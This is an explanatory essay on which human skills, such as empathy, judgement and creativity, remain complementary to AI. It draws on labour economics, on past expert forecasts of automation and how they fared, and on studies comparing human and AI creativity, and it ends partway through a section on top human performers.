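# Which human skills remain complementary to AI, and how confident can we be

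## What does it mean for a human skill to complement AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write reports, write code and read medical scans, and people choosing a course of study or a career want to know which of their skills will keep their value. The usual advice is to develop the skills that machines lack. Bussewitz (2026), *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts*, is a typical example, published by the Associated Press in June 2026. Bussewitz interviewed a Harvard business professor, the head of a workforce non-profit, a university instructor and staff at two consulting firms, and listed five skills: empathy, nurturing relationships, critical thinking, having a conscience, and making judgement calls. She included creative ideas under judgement calls.

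The advice may well be sound, but it is hard to test in this form because the people she quotes support it with four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Four claims behind one list

Bussewitz's headline is about a performance edge, meaning that people do a task better than AI does alone. A better model can overturn this claim most directly, and her interviewees know it. For example, Harvard professor Marco Iansiti limits one of his remarks to "this generation of AI".

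Amalia Kaufman, who teaches at the University of California, Irvine, defends critical thinking on different grounds. She argues that workers need expertise in their subject to check an AI's output and "know when it's wrong". Her argument is about people working with AI. When a person and an AI do better together than either could alone, researchers call the result human–AI synergy.

Maria Flynn, who runs the non-profit Jobs for the Future, talks about "durable skills" that make a worker "genuinely valuable at work". That is a claim about demand, and so about jobs and pay. Iansiti remembers a nurse who looked after him in hospital and says he would not have let a robot replace her. He might feel the same about a robot that did every procedure as well as she did, in which case his preference for a human protects her job.

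Any of these can be true while another is false. A person may have an advantage at one step of a process and still lose the work. In the linked-task model of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a firm can save money by having AI do several neighbouring steps in one run, even if a person would do one of them more cheaply.

It is also easier for AI to improve a person's performance than for the two to achieve synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers and found that people with AI outperformed people without it by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by an average of 0.35. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same researchers,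 calls the easier result "human augmentation" to distinguish it from synergy. An employer who compares staff with AI only to staff without it will not see whether AI alone would do better.

Demand for human workers can persist even where AI outperforms them at part of their job. According to Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, algorithms now read chest X-rays better than radiologists do, but someone still has to talk to the patient, coordinate with other clinicians and decide whether an abnormality calls for treatment. People can also prefer humans even when AI is much better. In the discussion under *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant points out that chess engines are cheaper and far stronger than the best human players, who still have jobs. This example covers only top players and doesn't show how many jobs such a preference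 can support.

Economists call a skill a complement to AI if it becomes more valuable and more in demand as AI gets better or cheaper, and a substitute if it loses value because AI can supply the same thing.

### Tasks, jobs and exposure

Most economic work on automation starts with tasks rather than jobs. A task is one unit of work, such as drafting a letter or reading a scan, and a job is a bundle of tasks that one worker performs. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used the US Department of Labor's occupational database, which covers 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, to assess which tasks a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could speed up. It counted a task as exposed if a model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs without lowering quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both applied this rule. About 80% of US workers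 had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19% had jobs in which at least half were.

The 19% measures exposure, which Eloundou and colleagues define "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", so it can't be read as a forecast of job losses. If a law firm's staff can draft contracts in half the time, the firm might take on twice as many clients or dismiss half its drafters, and the exposure score would be the same in either case. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) sets AI exposure aside as a measure partly for this reason, and adds that in many cases high exposure seems to go with rising wages.

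The history of office computers contains a clean example. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks in the United States. Both jobs contained many routine tasks that computers could take over, so an exposure score would have treated them much alike. Between 1980 and 2018 they went in opposite directions:

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
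|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain the split by which tasks remained after computers arrived. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes training. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks lost the expert tasks, such as checking stock against records and computing prices, and kept counting and shelving. Almost anyone could now do the work, so many more people entered it and pay fell. Pay and employment moved in opposite directions in both jobs, so the claim about demand is really two claims, one about pay and one about employment. Whether accounting clerks benefited depends on whether we consider those who stayed or the half million jobs that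 disappeared.

Whether workers keep their jobs depends on customer demand as well as on which tasks AI can do. If a service becomes cheaper and people respond by buying much more of it, a firm can automate part of the work and still need its staff. The elasticity of demand measures this response, and is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each one per cent fall in price. In the labour market simulated in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI workers raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when this elasticity was 1.5, and by less than one point when it was 4 or 8. AI did about a third of the work in every case. Economists disagree about how far the lesson of this simulation extends. In *Automation*, a review of the field, Restrepo (2023) argues that demand elasticities mainly decide which firms and industries grow at the expense of others, with no clear consequence for workers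 as a whole.

The scores have another weakness that matters particularly for the Associated Press list. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which Yin and colleagues applied the 2023 rules with three newer models as raters and found that mean exposure diverged 3.6-fold. The models' ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. The paper notes that these are the jobs in which judgment, relationships and unwritten know-how count for most. So the scores are least reliable for the skills that people most often call safe.

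### Absolute and comparative advantage

Economists call a performance edge an absolute advantage. According to long-standing trade theory, workers don't need one to keep a job, because a task should go to whoever has a comparative advantage in it, meaning whoever gives up least by doing it.

Noah Smith's essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion, illustrates the idea with a doctor. Suppose one unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value when spent on an hour's medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would waste $1,000. It is better to give the engineering to the AI and the appointment to the human, for a total of $2,200, unless the doctor could earn more than $1,200 an hour doing something else.

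The argument depends on computing power being scarce. Human time is a separate resource, so as long as there is too little computing power to do everything, some work remains for people. Smith presents this as a possibility and gives the main exception himself. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but most of them disappeared when motor vehicles arrived because the land and human attention they needed had become worth more in other uses. People and data centres both need energy, and if AI bids up the price of energy far enough, comparative advantage will not help people.

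The principle also doesn't settle how good the remaining jobs are. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the principle implies some human labour stays valuable in some arrangement, but leaves open the wages, the number of jobs and who collects the gains.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, no employer would pay a worker more than it costs to replace her work with computation. In Smith's example, matching the human doctor takes a fifth of a unit of computing power, which would earn $400 in engineering, so she could charge at most $400 an hour. Restrepo concludes that wages stay positive and, on average, end up higher than before such AI existed, while labour's share of total income shrinks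 towards zero.

Smith and Restrepo disagree about the price of computing power. Smith thinks it rises without limit as society grows richer, which would keep raising the doctor's $400. In Restrepo's model, the price settles at a constant, because once AI can do every kind of work that growth depends on, each extra unit of computing power adds as much output as the one before. If Restrepo is right, workers do not share in later growth.

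Restrepo's ceiling also leaves little room for people preferring a human. He grants that a therapist's "human touch" may be impossible to copy, but expects that enough computing power could make up for it. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human if a tireless system as skilled as the world's best therapists were available. His argument is at least arguable for therapy, but it fits chess badly, since spectators still follow human players even though stronger engines have been available for years.

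### The wage and the share

Comparative advantage explains who does what. To see what happens to pay, economists often use a formula with two inputs. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, apply it to occupations. Write A for the AI input, L for human labour and Y for output:

Y = [aA^r + (1−a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here a is the weight of AI in production, between 0 and 1, and r, which must be below 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r). An elasticity above 1 means that replacement is easy, and Steele and Cruz mention chatbots that write marketing copy in place of copywriters. When the elasticity is below 1, each input needs the other, as when an anaesthetist needs equipment to monitor a patient. At exactly 1, the formula takes the limiting form Y = A^a × L^(1−a).

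If each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, the human share of income is (1−a)L^r divided by the expression in the square brackets. Suppose a = 0.5, L = 1, and the AI input doubles from 1 to 2. Before the doubling, output is 1, the human share is 50% and the wage is 0.50, whatever the elasticity.

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. The AI term in the brackets falls to 0.5 × ½ = 0.25 and the human term stays at 0.5, so the human share is 0.5/0.75, or 67%. Output is 1/0.75 = 1.33, and the wage is 67% of that, or 0.89. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5. The AI term rises to 0.5 × √2 = 0.71, and the human share falls to 0.5/1.21, or 41%. Output is 1.21² = 1.46, and the wage is 0.60.

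| Elasticity of substitution | r | Output after AI doubles | Human share of income | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33 | 67% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 41% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.48 | 36% | 0.54 |

When AI and human labour depend on each other, abundant AI makes labour the scarce input, so workers receive most of the gain. When AI can replace people, output grows slightly more, but people receive less of it. The wage still rises in every row of the table, and it would stay at 0.50 even if AI and labour were perfect substitutes.

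Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, show that a 1% improvement in machines raises the wage by a percentage equal to the machines' share of income divided by the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines, which is always positive. Labour's share of income falls only if the elasticity exceeds 1. Better AI would therefore raise the wage for a skill with an elasticity of 2 but reduce its share of income, so anyone who calls a skill complementary has to specify which measure they mean. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that most published estimates put the elasticity between labour and machinery of all kinds at between 0.5 and 1, though some are higher. Those estimates describe the whole economy over past decades, so they are weak evidence about AI and any particular skill.

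### When AI takes over the task

Doubling A represents AI getting better at what it already does, but Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation is mostly machines taking over tasks that people used to do. In the formula, this raises AI's weight a at the expense of the human weight. In their model, automation makes production cheaper and increases output, which raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks. But it also leaves workers with fewer tasks, which lowers demand for labour. Labour's share falls whatever the elasticity, while the wage can rise or fall.

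In the simplest version of their model, the elasticity between tasks is 1. Suppose people and machines each do half of all tasks, with one unit of labour and two units of equally productive machines. If machines take over a further tenth of all tasks, output rises by 5%, labour's share falls from 50% to 40%, and the wage falls by 16%. If the machines are already ten times as productive before they take over those tasks, labour's share falls by the same amount, but output rises by 32% and the wage rises by 6%.

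Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about what they call "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough for firms to adopt but save little money. One example would be a chatbot that handles customer complaints for slightly less money than staff did. Restrepo's 2023 review adds that real wages fall for a group of workers only if the savings are small and those workers cannot easily move into tasks that machines have not taken. New tasks can also offset the loss if people have the comparative advantage in them.

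## Which skills did experts once think machines could not take over?

Economic theory doesn't identify the tasks in which people will keep a comparative advantage. Since 2003, economists and computer scientists have tried several times to name them, mostly by asking what machines could not do. Enough time has passed to check their answers.

### Tasks that nobody could write down as rules

The most influential attempt to identify these skills came from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), economists who wanted to explain why employers hired relatively more college graduates as they bought more computers. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* began with how programming worked at the time. A programmer had to tell the machine what to do in every situation, so a computer could take over a task only if someone could write the task down as explicit rules. The economists called such tasks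 routine. A nonroutine task is one that people can do without understanding the rules well enough to put them in code.

The 2003 paper took this idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A good driver can't pass on the skill by explaining how a car works. The paper's examples were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque, which most adults do easily but nobody could describe in enough detail for a program. Autor later named the problem after Polanyi in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014).

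Autor and colleagues sorted work into four groups and predicted what computers would do to each:

| Kind of task | Their examples | Predicted effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, mental | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Substantial substitution |
| Nonroutine, mental | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others | Strong complementarity |
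| Routine, manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Substantial substitution |
| Nonroutine, manual | Cleaning buildings, truck driving | Little of either |

In this scheme, neither truck drivers nor lawyers could be replaced by computers, but only the lawyers stood to gain from using them. A lawyer who can search every past case in minutes writes a better brief, whereas easy access to information does little for someone mopping a floor.

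The formula behind the prediction is a special case of the one in the previous section. Write R for routine labour, C for computers, N for nonroutine labour and Q for output:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here β is the weight of nonroutine work, between 0 and 1. Because R and C are added, computers can replace routine workers one for one, so the price of computing power caps the routine wage, as in Restrepo's model. The elasticity of substitution between routine and nonroutine work is 1. Suppose β is 0.5, there is one unit of nonroutine labour, and computing power costs 0.50 a unit. Firms then use one unit of routine input in total, and both kinds of worker earn 0.50. If the price of computing power halves, firms use four units of routine input. The routine wage falls to 0.25 and the nonroutine wage doubles to 1.00.

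The model makes it very valuable to do nonroutine work (N), but its algebra doesn't determine which work is nonroutine. Autor and colleagues decided that by asking which tasks programmers could write explicit rules for.

This worked well as an account of the past. Autor and colleagues scored jobs by their tasks and tracked the average American worker on a scale where 50 was the middle of the 1960 distribution. By 1998 the average had risen to 62 for nonroutine work with other people and 59 for nonroutine analysis, and had fallen to 44 for routine mental work. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest. They estimated that their model could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

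They wrote that flexible and creative tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers. In a footnote, they mentioned that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples and that later led to today's chatbots, were under development but had played little part so far.

Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, revisited the list fifteen years later and found that machines could do several of the tasks on it. Most major law firms used software to draft documents, and a Stanford system could identify skin cancer from a photograph as accurately as dermatologists could. General-purpose chatbots now draft contracts, suggest diagnoses and argue a case persuasively. All the "strong complementarity" tasks therefore need re-examining, because complementarity was expected on the assumption that computers would give lawyers information and lawyers would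 still do the writing.

### Driving

Levy and Murnane returned to driving in their book *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They described a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, who must take in other cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, trees and perhaps a policeman all at once. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would reproduce the driver's behavior.

Susskind dates the first driverless cars to 2005, though he concedes that they had little autonomy. By 2013 expert opinion had reversed. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, quoted the 2003 passage about city traffic as an example of how fast such judgements go out of date. They treated driving as a problem that engineers largely understood, and they put most transport and logistics workers in the first wave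 of people whom computers were likely to replace.

Autor was less impressed. He compared Google's experimental car to "a train running on invisible tracks" because it steered by checking its sensor data against maps that engineers had prepared by hand. If the road differed from the map, because of a detour or a police officer directing traffic, the car signaled its human operator to take over.

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary commercial service in some American cities. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, across six urban areas. Its cars routinely turn left across traffic. Autor's description still partly fits, since Waymo maps each area in detail before opening there and keeps staff who can advise a car remotely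 when its software can't interpret a situation.

Self-driving trucks are further behind. In May 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. There were still few such trucks at that point, and they kept to fixed highway routes.

Self-driving went from "hard to imagine" to a mass service in roughly two decades, so Levy and Murnane were wrong about what was possible. Frey and Osborne were right that it was possible but expected it too soon, at least for trucks, so anyone who quit truck driving in 2013 because of their forecast left too early.

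### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne kept the 2003 formula but redrew the line between work computers could take over (R) and work they could not (N). They argued that computers could do almost any task for which enough data existed, because machines could now learn from large collections of examples. Only tasks that required creative intelligence, social intelligence, or perception and manipulation remained in N. They called these "engineering bottlenecks" and thought computers unlikely to replace people in such work over the next decade or two.

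Their argument about creativity starts from the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of a creative idea as one that is both new and valuable. They thought machines could easily produce something new, since a program called AARON had already made thousands of drawings and another composed music in the style of famous composers. They thought value was harder because programmers would have to state "our creative values" clearly enough to encode them, and those values differ between cultures and change over time.

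The argument about social skill is similar. Computers struggled to recognise emotion in real time and struggled more to respond sensibly, and chat programs entered in an annual competition had never convinced the judges that they were human. Frey and Osborne put this down to the common sense that people use in conversation, which is hard to put into words but would have to be supplied to the machine.

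In both cases the barrier was again that nobody could write the knowledge down. This is odd, because the paper had just explained how learning from data removed that barrier for driving and reading handwriting. I suspect this is because in 2013 there were large datasets of roads and handwriting but no obvious equivalent for wit or tact.

They also qualified their forecast, saying that creative occupations would be safe "in the absence of engineering solutions", or, as they wrote ten years later, in the absence of major leaps. This condition makes the forecast hard to call false, but it gave readers little to act on, because Frey and Osborne did not estimate how likely a leap was. The Conversation's *Machines on the march threaten almost half of modern jobs* (2013) presented the conclusion to the public as career advice. It advised readers to hone their creative and social skills and said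 that "mercifully" it would be quite a while before machines outpaced them there.

OpenAI released ChatGPT nine years later. Other forecasters also had to move their dates. In 2017, the consultancy McKinsey estimated when machines would match people at a range of abilities, including creativity. In 2023, it moved its dates for creativity 20 to 25 years earlier.

Frey and Osborne published their own revision in the same year. Frey and Osborne, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, went through the bottlenecks one by one:

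| Bottleneck | What they gave up in 2023 | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence | Most dealings that happen remotely, such as telemarketing and call centres | Long-standing relationships that depend on meeting in person |
| Creative intelligence | New combinations of existing ideas, such as sequels and imitations of a style | Conceptual leaps into something entirely new |
| Perception and manipulation | Some recognition of objects, thanks to better computer vision | Work in unpredictable places, especially where mistakes are dangerous |

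They explained why the social and creative limits had moved. In 2013 they had written that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and some way of measuring how subtle the joke was. In 2023 they wrote, "We now have both." Chatbots had learned from a vast amount of human writing, and developers had used people's ratings of the answers to steer the chatbots towards better ones, without having to define a good joke.

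Frey and Osborne kept part of their claim about creativity and supported it with an example. Marcel Duchamp exhibited a urinal as a work of art in 1917, and they doubted that any system trained on impressionist paintings would have thought of it. They asked what a machine should optimise for when the aim is something entirely new. This argument is better than their 2013 one because it concerns what a machine can learn from examples and doesn't depend on anyone writing rules.

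But they also expected progress to slow. They thought developers were running out of text to train on, that the cost of training (more than $100 million for GPT-4) would deter investors, and that systems of this kind might not get much better. That forecast has held up poorly. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, and Frey and Osborne had used mathematicians in 2013 as an example of the creative work that computers would leave to people. It is debatable whether a proof is a conceptual leap in their sense, but it is clearly more original than a sequel.

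### Hands-on work

Frey and Osborne based their case for the manual bottleneck on the limits of robots, rather than on people's inability to explain their manual skills. Robots had trouble identifying objects in a cluttered room. They handled irregular objects unreliably, which matters in jobs with thousands of small variations a day, and they were bad at noticing and correcting mistakes such as dropping something. Engineers also found it difficult to build soft hands that could feel.

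Dexterity has held up best as a bottleneck, although Frey and Osborne expected engineers to overcome it first. They foresaw a wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, a slow period while engineers worked on dexterity, and then a second wave that would reach creative and social work. Their scores for individual jobs also rated people who worked with their hands as more exposed, on average, than people who worked with ideas. Jobs at high risk of automation averaged 36 on a scale of manual dexterity and 32 on originality, while jobs at low risk averaged 22 and 51. By 2023 they were citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remarked in 1988 that it is easier to give computers adult-level scores on intelligence tests than the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

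When machines have taken over manual work, engineers have usually changed the work first. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighting, which was automated without a robot that could climb a lamppost. Electric lamps made the job easy enough for children to do, and later a substation switched on the lamps for the whole street. Autor calls this approach environmental control, and his main example is the warehouse system that Amazon bought in 2012. Its robots only move shelves across a flat floor to a person, who picks out the goods. In 2014 he saw no workable robot substitute for that person. The 2003 table had listed "picking or sorting" among the routine tasks that computers would largely take over, so in this case the experts had expected too much of machines.

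Robots have since begun to do the picking too. In May 2025 Amazon announced a robot with a sense of touch and said it could handle about three quarters of the kinds of item in its warehouses, while people handle the rest. Homes are harder, and Frey and Osborne had singled them out in 2013 as a typical unstructured place. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, though it often performed imperfectly. Later that year 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot and planned to have staff steer it remotely through chores it had not yet learned. Cleaners, plumbers and care workers therefore still have a large performance edge on physical tasks. But the robots of 2025 improved by learning from examples, as chatbots had, so the edge may not be permanent.

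Frey and Osborne also attributed this bottleneck to the harm that mistakes can cause. A fatal crash can't be corrected afterwards, unlike an invented reference in an essay. Waymo's growth suggests that high stakes delay automation but don't prevent it, provided that a company can show a good enough safety record.

### What learning from examples changed

Autor explained the change using the example of recognising a chair. A programmer might define a chair as an object with legs, a seat and a back. That definition leaves out chairs without legs, and if the programmer relaxes it, the program starts to accept tables. A child can tell chairs from tables but can't explain how. Machine learning needs no such definition. Engineers give the program many labelled pictures, and it works out statistically which features make "chair" the likely label.

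In 2014 Autor still doubted that machine learning would go far enough. A chair is made for sitting on, and he thought a program that only compared appearances would struggle with that idea, since a traffic cone also looks a little like a seat. He reported that some computer scientists expected larger datasets and faster machines to solve the problem, while others thought such programs would always miss the important exceptions. The optimists have been largely right, since current models can explain what the objects in a photograph are for.

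Autor holds that learning programs succeed because they uncover the unwritten rules that people follow. Susskind thinks this explanation is still mistaken, because many of these programs find rules of their own. His best example is AlphaGo, which beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which experts had long considered a terrible move, and went on to win. A later version learned by playing against itself for three days, without any human games.

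The disagreement matters for anyone who hopes to stay ahead of AI. If machines can only recover what skilled people already do, they need skilled people to learn from and will tend to level off near the human standard. Susskind's examples give no reason to expect either limit. He is persuasive, though a little unfair to the 2003 paper. Autor and colleagues noted that a machine can replace a person without copying how they work. For example, cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work without being able to verify a signature. But the paper applied this point to tasks redesigned for machines and overlooked it for tasks that machines learn.

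Susskind's replacement for the old test is less useful than his criticism of it. He proposes that machines will take over tasks that are "routinisable", meaning that a machine could do them by some routine, whether or not it resembles the way humans do them. This is almost certainly true but hard to apply in advance, because we usually find out that a routine exists when someone builds it.

### The 47% of jobs at risk

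Frey and Osborne are best known for estimating that 47% of US employment, about 65 million of the 138 million jobs they covered, was at high risk of computerisation. This estimate seems wrong in the opposite direction, and many people read it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations they felt confident about as automatable or not. They chose "automatable" only if they thought computers could do every task in the job. They then described each occupation by nine scores from the US Department of Labor's database, including originality, persuasion, caring for others and finger dexterity. A statistical model learned how the scores related to the labels and estimated the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the study. Jobs with a probability above 0.7 counted as high risk.

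They checked the model a hundred times, each time training it on half of the 70 labelled jobs and testing it on the other half. Given one job they had labelled automatable and one they had not, the model rated the first as more automatable about 90% of the time. This shows that their labels were consistent, but not that they were right. The test compares the model with the same people's opinions, so the model would reproduce any mistakes they made about what computers would be able to do.

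Frey and Osborne stated most of the other limits themselves. The 47% covers what would become technically possible over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. They left out wages, the price of machines and regulation, and ignored jobs that might change or appear because of automation.

The paper's probabilities were a poor guide to which workers would lose their jobs within ten years. It gave telemarketers a 99% probability of computerisation, and their number fell by more than half between 2013 and 2023, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. But it gave accountants and auditors 94%, and their number grew from about 1.1 million to 1.4 million. Heavy-truck drivers, at 79%, went from about 1.6 million to 2 million. Total US employment rose by more than 20 million between 2013 and 2025. The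 paper's period of "a decade or two" runs until 2033, so its estimate of what is technically possible could still turn out to be roughly right, or even too low.

Autor warned of this error in 2014, arguing that commentators overstate how far machines replace people and overlook how far they make people more productive. He cited farming, whose share of American workers fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000 without causing mass unemployment. His view of jobs has held up much better than his view that machines faced "immense" difficulties with judgement and common sense. Susskind would reply that displaced workers could move to other work in the past because machines couldn't do most other tasks, and that fewer such tasks remain. We can't settle this with figures up to 2025, since they mostly come from before AI could do much office work.

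### Applying the record to today's lists

These failed predictions are weaker evidence against lists of safe skills than they look. Susskind collected failures to make a point, and nobody has drawn up a full list of such predictions and scored them. The half of the 2003 hypothesis about routine work did well. Some of the failures are also less clear-cut than they sound. Susskind mentions a claim that computers could not identify a bird from a fleeting glimpse, which an app supposedly refuted within the year, but the app works from a photograph. He also mentions the claim that computers could not wait on tables, which two restaurant chains answered with 100,000 tablets that handled ordering and payment but did not carry the food.

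We can learn more from the reasons experts gave than from the skills they listed. They thought machines could not take over legal writing, city driving, humour and conversation because nobody could spell out how people do them. This argument has failed repeatedly, so it deserves very little weight when it reappears in current lists, for instance as the claim that judgement or creativity is too subtle to reduce to a formula. Arguments based on a task's physical difficulty or the consequences of errors have held for longer, but they can also fail, as they have for driving.

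Some of the reasons behind the Associated Press list are of neither sort. Marco Iansiti's remark about "this generation of AI" is a proviso much like Frey and Osborne's, and it has the same drawback, because he doesn't say when the next generation will arrive or what it will change. His wish for a human nurse concerns what customers want. None of the failed predictions rested mainly on that, so their failure is almost no evidence about whether patients will still want a person at the bedside once a machine can do the same work.

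## Is AI as good as people at coming up with ideas?

Creative ideas are one of the easier items on Bussewitz's list to check, because psychologists have tested idea generation in people for decades and a chatbot can take the same tests.

### How the tests work

Most of the tests measure divergent thinking, which means producing many varied and unusual answers to an open question. In the Alternate Uses Task, test-takers list unusual uses for an everyday object. For a brick, a paperweight is a better answer than building a house. In the Divergent Association Task, from 2021, test-takers name ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible.

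Researchers disagree about how to score the answers. Some average several trained people's ratings of each answer. Others ask an AI model to grade the answers against written instructions. The Divergent Association Task uses software that measures how far apart words are in meaning. The software gives each word an embedding, a list of numbers based on the contexts in which the word appears in a huge collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

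The similarity of two words' lists is close to 1 for near-synonyms and close to 0 for unrelated words. The distance between two words is 100 × (1 − similarity), and a person's score is the average distance over all pairs of words they write. Suppose someone writes "cat", "dog" and "thimble", with a similarity of 0.8 between cat and dog and 0.1 for the other two pairs. The distances are 20, 90 and 90, so the score is 67. If "treaty" replaces "dog" and all three similarities are 0.1, the score rises to 90. People average about 80. Nobody has to rate the answers, so researchers can give the test to very many people, and the biggest comparisons with AI use it.

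### Average people against AI

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Across 100 comparisons between people and AI working alone, AI scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on average, which is indistinguishable from no difference. But the results varied widely. AI scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than people on the Alternate Uses Task and 0.72 lower in creative writing. It scored 0.92 higher than members of the public and 0.22 lower than people from universities.

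There are two more reasons not to rely on the overall figure. First, 52 of the 100 comparisons came from a single paper, according to Holzner and colleagues' list of experiments. That paper compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and two Chinese models with 467 people recruited at a university, and ranked the best models at the 52nd percentile of people. Holzner and colleagues found that the result barely changed when they removed the comparisons one at a time, but this can't show the influence of a paper that supplied more than half of them. Second, they found signs that some studies favourable to AI were missing. A standard correction for this turns AI's small deficit into a lead of 0.36.

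Another meta-analysis covered 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025, with 115 comparisons. AI did slightly better than people, but the difference could be due to chance. The analysis found no clear difference among GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Neither average describes AI in late 2026. About half of Holzner and colleagues' results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-4 from March 2023. Some of the other models were much weaker. One of the papers on creative writing tested twelve chatbots, seven of them free models such as Dolly, Koala and Vicuna that few people would now choose for the job. GPT-4 did better than the pool, with a lead of 0.50 over people. Holzner and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, so they could hardly include models released after that.

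It isn't clear that newer models have pulled ahead on the Divergent Association Task. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025. GPT-4 and several other models beat the average person, but GPT-4 Turbo, a later release, did worse than GPT-4. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) reports no evidence, across 14 models, that newer ones were more creative. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models, the largest with 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found that scores rose with size, but by less and less.

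The largest direct comparison also found a tie. *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, Nature Human Behaviour, 2026) compared word lists from 9,198 people with about 215,000 lists from various AI models. Both groups averaged about 79, with people very slightly ahead. Haipeng Shen said in *Beating the Bot* (2026), an article in the University of Hong Kong's HKU Bulletin, that this makes sense because models learn from human writing, so "on average, they should score the same as us". Susskind's examples suggest otherwise. Shen's explanation fits this test, but it can't be a general rule, because AI is well ahead on some other tests and was behind on writing.

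Newer models look much stronger when an answer has to be both unusual and sensible. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) compared 35 models with 75 people on combining concepts. People found a valid analogy 33% of the time and the models 53% of the time. Every model's average score was higher than the people's, mainly because people often failed to find a connection that worked.

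*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) gathered 67 written tests of creativity, from brainstorming to humour, and ran 83 models released between 2024 and 2026 on them. Recent models scored highest, led by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Because the tests reward more than unusual word choice, the results suggest that models have improved at producing usable ideas, even if their word lists have not become much more varied.

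### The best people and everyone else

Researchers who find that AI matches or beats the average person usually add that the best people are still ahead. *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, a 2023 experiment, already found this. Three chatbots beat 256 people on average at the Alternate Uses Task, but the best human ideas matched or exceeded the chatbots'.

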